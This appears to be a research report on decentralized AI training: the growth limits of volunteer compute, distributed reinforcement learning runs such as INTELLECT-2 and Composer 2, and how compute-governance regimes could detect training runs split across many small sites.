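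Pluralis-8B is also weaker evidence about home computers than the term "consumer GPUs" suggests. The median outside machine had 504 GB of RAM, many times what a gaming computer has, and a 703-megabit download connection. Many of these machines were probably servers fitted with gaming cards. Professional cards became more common during the run, and by late June only about 40 percent of the outside cards were gaming models.

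Pluralis also provided much of the hardware. Its machines ran the first and last stages of the model, which accounted for 30 percent of the total rated computing power, and it kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those 20 machines were the same type as the others, Pluralis supplied about 56 percent of the total. Its machines also averaged the weights.

Pluralis had more volunteers than its system could take. Clients at 612 internet addresses applied, and 208 got in at least once, but Pluralis admitted no more than about 60 outside machines at a time. It chose not to add its own machines to the overloaded last stage, because more copies of that stage would have been more likely to drift apart. Covenant AI, by contrast, had too few participants with the right servers.

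### Growth and its limits

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for the largest runs overall. If both rates continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

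The 20-fold rate reflects a very low starting point. If compute grew 600,000-fold to reach the size of these runs, the earliest projects used around 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in under an hour. A few interested people with real servers are enough to produce this kind of early growth, but continuing it would soon require more chips than any volunteer network has ever had.

Epoch AI looked at earlier networks to estimate a realistic ceiling. The largest volunteer computing project was Folding@home, in which people's computers simulated the movements of proteins for medical research. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly half the compute used to train Llama 3 405B. This comparison is generous to training over the internet, because Folding@home's computers worked on separate simulations and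 didn't have to exchange gradients.

A comparison with Bitcoin gives a higher ceiling of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, since Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, roughly the cost of a gigawatt data centre. Jaghouar and colleagues also note that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to over 10 gigawatts in 12 years. They argue that with the right incentives, pooled computing power could exceed that of any single training site.

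Bitcoin shows how much money a decentralized network can attract, but not how much AI hardware is available to one. Bitcoin miners' chips can only do Bitcoin's calculation, so they can't train AI models. Anyone can check a miner's answer almost instantly, whereas Covenant AI's validator had to test updates on samples of data. Owners of AI chips can already rent them to other customers, so a training network has to offer them something better.

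The world's stock of AI computing power was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and the largest single data centre had about 300,000, less than 2 percent. Some of the rest is idle at any given time, but Epoch AI doubted that a decentralized project could get access to more than a fraction of it.

Epoch AI concluded from Folding@home and Bitcoin that the largest decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, which would sustain their current growth rate for another three to six years. It didn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

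Covenant's network was also probably smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which is about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. Under the settings published later, each server processed 11.8 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes, so 20 servers would have performed about 10^20 FLOP per round, or 8 × 10^16 per second. That is nearly 4,000 times less than the data centre and about a thirtieth of Folding@home's peak.

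### Has the growth continued?

The published runs suggest that growth in training compute has slowed sharply. Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and came about 16 months later, a growth rate of less than 5 times a year. Growth of 20 times a year from INTELLECT-1 would have led to a run of about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP by November 2026, about 50 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B, the most recent of the three, used only half as much compute as INTELLECT-1, though on much less powerful machines.

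The trend is rough because it is based on a few runs, and one large project could restore the earlier rate. FLOP totals also don't capture the progress from invited participants to open networks.

The gap to the frontier has probably widened since then. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP as 100 times larger than Grok 4, which puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in mid-2025, they would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, or 10,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Even if no run had exceeded Grok 4's compute, the ratio would be about 1,000.

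If decentralized training returned to growing 20-fold a year while the frontier kept growing 5-fold, it would close a gap of that size in five to seven years. At its pace since INTELLECT-1, it would not catch up.

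## Are reinforcement learning and fine-tuning easier to spread out than pretraining?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is easier to spread out than pretraining because most of its machine time goes into inference. Machines in different places can generate the model's attempts without exchanging data. Only the weight updates need closely linked chips. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) keeps the trainer, which computes the gradients, in its cluster and allows the machines that generate attempts to be anywhere.

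Miahi says in *RL Post-Training on Macs* that generation often takes more than 90 percent of a reinforcement learning run's time. Generation needs only a third as many operations per token as training, but reading weights from memory slows it down, so Epoch AI expects it to take more chip hours than the backward pass. The trainer also discards many generated attempts because they would teach the model nothing.

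### One round of asynchronous RL

The best-documented decentralized example is INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect ran for two weeks in 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The company's own cluster did the training, while strangers' machines generated the attempts. As *INTELLECT-2* describes it, a round went as follows:

1. **Send out the weights.** The cluster uploads the new weights to relay servers, and the workers download them in pieces.
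2. **Generate.** The workers write 16 answers to each math or coding problem.
3. **Score.** A program gives each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, with a small deduction for missing a requested length.
4. **Check and filter.** Validators reject attempts from workers that ran the wrong model. The trainer then drops problems on which all 16 attempts did equally well.
5. **Update.** With 4,096 useful attempts in hand, the cluster makes eight weight updates of 512 attempts each.

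The filter follows from how the update works. In its simplest form, the method compares each answer's score with the average score for the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 wrong, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

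Sending the weights took 14 minutes on average. The workers then needed another 22 minutes to supply a full batch of checked attempts, and the updates took about 22 more. Running these stages one after another would have left the training chips idle for more than half of each round. Prime Intellect made the method asynchronous by running the stages at the same time, so the workers were always generating with weights from at least two rounds earlier. Generating attempts used four to four and a half times as much compute as training.

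Anyone could join, so a worker might try to earn its reward with a smaller model. To guard against this, each worker had to submit a compact fingerprint of its model's internal activations. A validator can recompute the fingerprint in a single pass over the finished text, up to 100 times faster than the worker generated it. This check is much stronger than the one Covenant AI had for weight updates.

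INTELLECT-2 was barely better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. It scored 78.8 percent on AIME 2024, a competition math exam, against 76.6 for QwQ-32B, and 67.8 against 66.1 on a coding test, but it was slightly worse at following instructions. Kryś and colleagues cite outside tests in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B overall, although they couldn't tell whether decentralization was to blame. QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of RL, which left little to gain. INTELLECT-2 is therefore weak evidence about how much a model can gain from decentralized RL, though it is good evidence that the system works.

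### How old can the weights be?

The current model may no longer be likely to write an attempt that was generated with old weights, so learning from it can push the weights in a bad direction. To track this, trainers divide the current model's probability of choosing each token by the probability when the worker chose it. A token whose probability rose from 1 percent to 10 percent has a ratio of 10, and a few such tokens can dominate an update.

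Some delay does no visible harm. Before the main run, Prime Intellect trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on attempts up to four steps old, and its reward rose as fast as with fresh ones. When training the company's next model, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025, *INTELLECT-3*) ignored tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5 and discarded any attempt generated by more than eight versions of the model. A single attempt can come from several versions because workers switch to new weights partway through. Without that switching, each step took more than twice as long.

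A delay of eight steps may be close to the limit, since one well-known update rule collapsed at that delay in an early test. Other kinds of training are more sensitive to delay. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that a model tolerates little lag when it learns from a teacher's corrections to its own current output.

Besides old weights, mismatch can also arise because two programs can compute different probabilities from identical weights. Senghaas and colleagues found that this alone could crash a run after several days. Mixed hardware makes the mismatch worse, so a scattered run needs more careful correction than a central one.

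### Sending 32 billion weights

At 16 bits each, 32 billion weights take up 64 GB. The table shows how long the trainer takes to send one full copy, and to send only a hundredth as much data.

| Link | All weights, 64 GB | Changes only, 0.64 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre port, 50 GB/s | 1.3 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 8.5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| US home download | 27 minutes | 16 seconds |
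| US home upload | 2.1 hours | 75 seconds |

Relay servers let the trainer upload each version of the model once instead of once per worker. Without relays, a trainer on a home connection would need almost nine days to send one version to 100 workers one by one. After a single upload to the relays, the distribution time depends on the workers' download speeds.

The hundredfold saving comes from rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of the 16-bit weights stay the same from one RL step to the next. The trainer also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which nearly every weight changes, but most of these changes are too small to alter the rounded 16-bit values. A 16-bit weight of 0.02 changes only if the precise value shifts by roughly 0.02/256, or 0.00008. At a typical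 RL learning rate, one update shifts it by about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 updates in the same direction to change the 16-bit value. The trainer sends only the 16-bit weights that changed, and each worker rebuilds exactly the model it would have downloaded in full.

This cut the bandwidth needed to keep the chips 90 percent busy from 20 gigabits per second to 0.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model with a new version every 50 seconds. The lower figure is below the median American home download speed. The method depends on the small learning rates used in RL and on the Adam family of update rules. Jiang lists as an open question whether it also works with Muon, the update rule used to train INTELLECT-3.

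The workers send little data back. Even if all 4,096 attempts in an INTELLECT-2 round ran to 10,000 tokens each, their text would total about 160 MB, and each worker would upload only its share.

Splitting the trainer itself is harder. Miahi and Belilovsky combined their method with DiLoCo so that several trainers could work separately for eight steps, then exchange only the changes that matter. The results matched ordinary DiLoCo, and each message for the 7-billion-parameter model shrank from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. Keeping the chips 90 percent busy still required 2.6 gigabits per second, far more than a typical home connection offers.

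Training often doesn't need to be split across servers. At 12 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and running averages, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 384 GB, which fits in one eight-chip H100 server with room for activations. A trillion-parameter model would need about 20 such servers.

### Larger runs since INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in one place on 512 H200 chips. Senghaas and colleagues say the cluster had a fast network because the slowest messages in the all-reduce set the speed of training. During reinforcement learning, that reason applied only to the 16 servers that trained the model. Another 44 generated attempts and could in principle have been elsewhere. But the run also had a large fine-tuning stage that used all 512 chips for ordinary training, so the company needed the whole cluster anyway.

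A single company, the coding-tool maker Cursor, carried out the largest scattered RL run with published details. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with 1.04 trillion parameters while clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts. After each step, the trainer uploaded the changes to the model to ordinary cloud storage, and the clusters downloaded them without connecting directly to the trainer. The changes came to a few gigabytes. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* quotes a larger figure from Fireworks, which ran Cursor's inference, of 20.3 GiB on average for a 1,024 GiB model. A home with a median American internet connection could download 20.3 GiB in about nine minutes, although it couldn't run the model.

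By this report's definitions, Cursor's run was distributed, not decentralized. No run that pools many owners' machines appears to have passed INTELLECT-2's 32 billion parameters by late 2026. Research systems such as *ECHO-2* (2026) and *AuroraRL* (2026) scatter generation but keep a central trainer, as INTELLECT-2 did.

Progress has been clearer at small scale. Miahi trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model with one B200 chip and 14 Macs in four countries, including a laptop that its owner kept using. Each update took about 90 MB instead of 9 GB. The model had to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its success rate on new questions rose from 29 to 63 percent. Fourteen Macs were enough to keep the B200 fully occupied, so adding more would have helped only with more training capacity.

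### Fine-tuning with fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the traffic by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a d × d weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is small. With d = 8,192 and r = 16, W has 67 million weights, while B and A together have 262,144, about 0.4 percent as many.

If a 70-billion-parameter model consisted entirely of such matrices, the replicas would exchange about 0.55 GB per step instead of 140 GB. Uploading that from a typical American home would take about a minute instead of hours. Training would also use less memory, because the gradients and running averages cover only the added weights and need about 3 GB, on top of 140 GB for the frozen model.

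LoRA cuts the arithmetic by only about a third, from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to about 4. The backward pass skips the gradients for the frozen weights but still has to carry the error back through every layer. LoRA's small matrices also limit how much the model can change. Cursor, which had the hardware, updated all the weights.

### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

Distillation trains a model on text written by a stronger one. Writing the text is inference, so the work can easily be spread across devices, and the training that follows is short. The first fine-tuning stage of INTELLECT-3 used about 217 billion tokens, including a lot of step-by-step reasoning by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. With 12 billion parameters active per token, the usual formula gives 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train INTELLECT-1. Four eight-chip H100 servers running at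 40 percent of peak speed could do that in two weeks.

*INTELLECT-2* reports results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It scored 69.9 percent on AIME 2024, fairly close to the 78.6 percent scored by DeepSeek-R1, which is about 20 times its size. QwQ-32B, which started from the same pretrained model and went through RL, scored 76.6 percent. The two 32-billion-parameter models also differed in their training data, so the gap between them isn't a clean measure of either method.

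### How much do these stages add?

Cursor's training produced a large gain, but its size is hard to measure. Kimi K2.5, the open model Cursor started from, scored 36.0 percent on Cursor's own test of realistic coding work, and Composer 2, the resulting model, scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7 in Cursor's setup, but Kimi's developer had reported 73.0 for the original model, which would leave almost no gain. The improvement was largest on the kind of task Cursor trained for, and some of it came from extra pretraining on code before the RL began.

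Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. Some think it mostly makes the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, RL should raise the average success rate but not the chance of at least one success in many attempts, yet Cursor saw both rise. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) credits post-training, and RL in particular, with drawing out the coding abilities of today's assistants.

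None of this gives a simple ratio between the contributions of pretraining and RL, and the split of compute at the frontier isn't public. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a very large future run to go to RL attempts and synthetic data instead of pretraining, but it gives no percentage. If RL took half of a frontier run's compute, and generation took the same share of RL as it took of INTELLECT-3's servers, a little over a third of the run's compute could leave the main cluster.

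### The need for a base model

All these methods start from a pretrained model, and RL needs one that succeeds at least occasionally. If a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 81 percent chance of containing a correct one. At a 0.1 percent success rate, the chance is 1.6 percent, and nearly all the computing is wasted. Prime Intellect had this problem with a 7-billion-parameter model, whose reward hardly improved until the team removed the problems that were too hard or too easy for it.

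INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 all began with open weights from Chinese developers. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes Cursor's use of an open model as a deliberate shortcut that let it put a useful model in front of customers quickly. But the quality of the starting model still affects the result of RL. When Cursor gave a smaller model varying amounts of extra pretraining and then the same RL, the versions that predicted code better also earned more reward. Someone who can't pretrain can still improve a model considerably, but depends on others to release better starting models.

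## What gives a large training run away, and does splitting it hide it?

Fine-tuning starts from a model that someone has already pretrained, and pretraining frontier models takes some of the largest industrial sites in the world. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five sites with the most power.

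| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to these power figures. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database can together draw 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Colossus 2 could repeat the training of Llama 3 405B in about 18 hours if it ran at 40 percent of its peak speed.

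The largest sites are also getting easier to spot. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months.

### Power, heat and construction

From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three kinds of equipment that together set it apart: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show cooling fans, but they show signs of construction such as cleared land and new roofs. When Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land. They recognized the buildings because they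 resembled those at an Amazon site the analysts already knew in Indiana.

Local governments hold more detailed records. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and power of its generators. Analysts can also use permits to check estimates made from images. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which works out at 212 megawatts of heat removal.

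Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its analysts once estimated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Even so, the method works without the owner's cooperation, and in countries that would not admit inspectors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, mainly from satellite images and company statements, that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The many sites below 100 megawatts are the hardest to find in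 news reports.

### Purchases, staff and customer records

Chip sales also leave records, because nearly all advanced AI chips come through a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, three firms make the fast memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how many chips can be traced through sales records. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, counted in H100-equivalents, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Another 1.1 million are in Chinese hands, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

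A large project also employs many people who know about it, from researchers to cooling technicians. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as a highly feasible way to find secret AI projects, and says governments could have these methods ready within a year.

Developers that rent chips leave records with the chips' owners. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, so Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave know roughly how much computing each developer has.

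Splitting a run across many sites reduces the power, heat and construction at each one, but the developer still has to buy at least as many chips and needs more people to install and maintain them.

### Linking large sites

Companies already link data centres, mainly because no single location can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI worked out how far they could take this, with a design for a 10-gigawatt training run. It has 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, on a ring of 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would hold 3.7 million chips, enough to perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. The network has to meet the following requirements:

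- Training a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion, takes 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take at most 4.8 seconds.
- If communication is to add no more than 5 percent, the sites have to combine their gradients in under 250 milliseconds.
- A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. In the remaining time, the gradients get through if each link carries 6 petabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.
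- The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

This design synchronizes at every step, so it needs none of the low-communication methods. It would also be hard to hide. Its smallest site would have 300 megawatts, and Epoch AI sized a 170-megawatt Huawei site mainly from satellite images. The developer would also need permits to lay cable across several states and would spend about $150 billion on servers alone.

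The reason for such a design is access to power, not secrecy. In the United States, a request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months, and utilities prefer several moderate customers to one very large one. Epoch AI still expects companies to build single large campuses where they can, because linked sites add engineering work and points of failure. A developer would need a thousand sites to bring each one in the design down to 10 megawatts.

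### Where satellite images stop helping

A data centre starts to look unusual from above at roughly ten megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this to its cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Very, on a building of only 2,000 m² |
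| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar to 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. It comes mainly from one open-source program, written by Joshua Clymer, that picks out data centres in satellite images. In the available sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but there were only four smaller sites. Intelligence agencies with better images may do better. But these figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

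Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and telephone exchanges draw a steady load day and night, just as data centres do. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. If those chips had been divided evenly among four sites, each site would have drawn about 5 megawatts. Satellite images alone therefore might not reveal a run of that size.

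### The thresholds in law and in proposals

Current laws regulate training by total operations. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report incidents and disclose their safety practices. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order also required reports of any cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second, the speed of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision.

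Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter scheme in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that far surpasses people. Their draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, and move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility.

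Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, fill two servers and draw 20 kilowatts, about as much as 16 households. At full 16-bit speed, they would take just over a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A single unmonitored group would therefore need two years to break the ban, but several working together could do it sooner.

### Rahman's model of many small sites

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), Robi Rahman, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculated what such groups could achieve. Rahman assumes that each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit connection with 100 milliseconds of latency. The sites can train for up to two years, using methods from the DiLoCo family, which synchronize only occasionally. Splitting the hardware wouldn't make a banned run legal, so the question is whether anyone would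 find it.

Rahman starts from C, the number of operations that the chips put into training, and makes two deductions.

**Losses from distribution.** The local-equivalent compute is the amount a single cluster would need to make the same progress:

C_local = C × η

The efficiency η is a product of several factors. Infrequent synchronization lowers η by 2 to 10 percent, and compressing the messages lowers it by about 1 percent. The number of replicas usually has the largest effect, with a factor between 0.90 and 0.15. Another factor applies if one copy of the model spans several sites that have to compress the activations they exchange.

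**Losses from a model that is too small.** A site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. In a long run, that model goes through far more text than is efficient for its size, and a larger model would have learned more from the same amount of computing. The quality-adjusted compute is what a well-proportioned model would have needed to reach the same quality:

C_quality = C_local × χ

For example, 34 sites perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, which is equivalent to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster (η = 0.37). The model has 160 billion parameters and trains on seven times the efficient amount of text, which reduces the equivalent to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP (χ = 0.63).

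| Target | Sites | η | C_local | C_quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 0.37 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 625 | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 0.39 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

Small sites could therefore pass every threshold above, but the returns diminish quickly. Going from 34 sites to 4,706 costs over 120 times as much and raises quality-adjusted compute 3.3-fold. The resulting model would match a well-proportioned one trained on about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half the compute used to train Llama 3 405B in 2024.

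The 4,706 sites would contain about 75,000 H100s. In one data centre, at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, the same chips would finish 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks. Most of the slowdown from splitting the run seems to come from chips waiting for data, because each copy of the model spans two sites and has to send activations between them over a 100-megabit link.

### How reliable are these estimates?

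The result for 10^24 FLOP needs little extrapolation, because Covenant-72B, the largest model trained over the internet so far, took about half that much compute. Its participants used servers with eight B200 chips. Each server is worth about 18 H100-equivalents, just over the proposed limit.

Even this result depends on a long run. In six months, the two sites would complete only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the ban. Rahman's two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

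T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. If they are high, a developer does better to start later with better chips and methods. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow yearly growth to 6 percent for hardware efficiency, 50 percent for software efficiency and 3 percent for spending. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to about 0.49, which gives a limit of two years. At the growth rates Rahman uses for today's unregulated industry, the limit is four and a half months.

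The larger results are much less certain because Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters, while the largest configuration has 2,353 replicas of a 180-billion-parameter model. The experiments described earlier by Belilovsky and colleagues offer a partial check, using 96 replicas of a small model. Their losses were equivalent to dividing compute by about ten with AdamW, the usual optimizer, and by 2.2 with the best alternative. Rahman's model falls between the two, dividing compute by 3.9 for 101 sites.

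The figure for 10^26 FLOP looks optimistic by comparison. Its efficiency of 0.39 is slightly higher than the 0.37 for 34 sites despite having about 70 times as many replicas, probably because these replicas synchronize every 3 steps instead of every 19. But Belilovsky and colleagues found that most of the damage from adding replicas remains even when they synchronize at every step. Rahman acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about values above 10^26. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good text. By the usual formula, the 34-site run needs about 29 trillion tokens and the 4,706-site run about 235 trillion, roughly 16 times what Meta used for Llama 3.

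Some of the assumptions may instead be too pessimistic. Covenant AI compressed its messages nearly ten times as much as Rahman assumed in the first version of the model, with almost no loss of quality. Researchers are still improving compression methods.

### Who owns enough chips?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued against such worries in comments to Transformer more than a year before Rahman's paper came out. They said that splitting a run doesn't change who can afford it, so a government can keep watching the dozen or so companies with enough computing for a frontier model. For developers that rent computing, they suggested that cloud providers share information with the government, which would reveal a customer who spread one run across several providers.

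Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone has about a quarter.

The argument is strong for frontier models. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 24 times the quality-adjusted compute of Rahman's $3.8 billion configuration. A developer rich enough to match that with small sites would almost certainly be either a company that governments already watch or a state.

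The argument is much weaker for thresholds that stay fixed as the frontier advances. The 34-site run needs 544 chips, and a government that watched a dozen companies could easily miss the buyer. Smaller or unknown owners have enough chips for about 6,000 such runs. Heim and Pilz also pointed out that each data centre would still be too big to keep secret and that linking them would take large fibre construction projects, which is true of Epoch AI's design. Each of Rahman's sites, however, is at most a couple of racks with an ordinary internet connection.

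### What could still detect a split run

Rahman rated several countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden on everyone else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
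| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not test results. Rahman recommends all of the measures except bandwidth caps. In the model, capping connections at 10 megabits would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but governments would have to hold everyone's internet far below today's speeds.

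A chip registry records who owns each chip and every sale or disposal. It is well suited to detecting split training runs, because they need more chips than a centralized run to get the same result. Some proposals add a location check, in which a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server.

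Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips from the factory whatever the threshold, because so few factories make them. Existing chips would be harder to track, because they don't have the location check and many can't get it through an update. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 is more than Rahman's largest configuration needs.

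Existing and proposed rules measure a cluster by speed alone. Fifty of NVIDIA's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory instead of 1,280, so they can train a much larger model. Rahman proposes requiring registration for any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. This would cut the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites for the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50 percent more. However, the cheapest and the most expensive configurations in the table of results already use sites of 16 H100s, so the new limit wouldn't affect them.

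**Whistleblowers.** Each additional site needs more people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could report the project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.

A calculation illustrates how much the number of sites matters. Suppose the authorities have a 1 percent chance per year of discovering each site, and that finding one exposes the rest. Over two years, they would catch a 2-site run about 4 percent of the time, a 34-site run half the time and a 4,706-site run almost always. The 1 percent is only an example, and a state that can intimidate its own employees could make it much lower.

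*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent ways to verify a treaty. Three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, and the other three use security features inside chips or monitoring devices attached to them. These technical methods could eventually give more precise evidence, but they need much more research first, and inspectors can only attach devices to chips they have found. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are available now, but their value depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

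Large data centres are unmistakable from the inside, so an inspector who arrives at short notice can quickly confirm or rule out a suspicion. Rahman cites the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia as a precedent, with 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors can't search thousands of ordinary buildings, so they need a tip or a purchase record to know where to go. One site can hold evidence of the other sites in its network, but newer training methods keep working when some sites drop out, so Rahman advises inspecting a network's suspected sites together.

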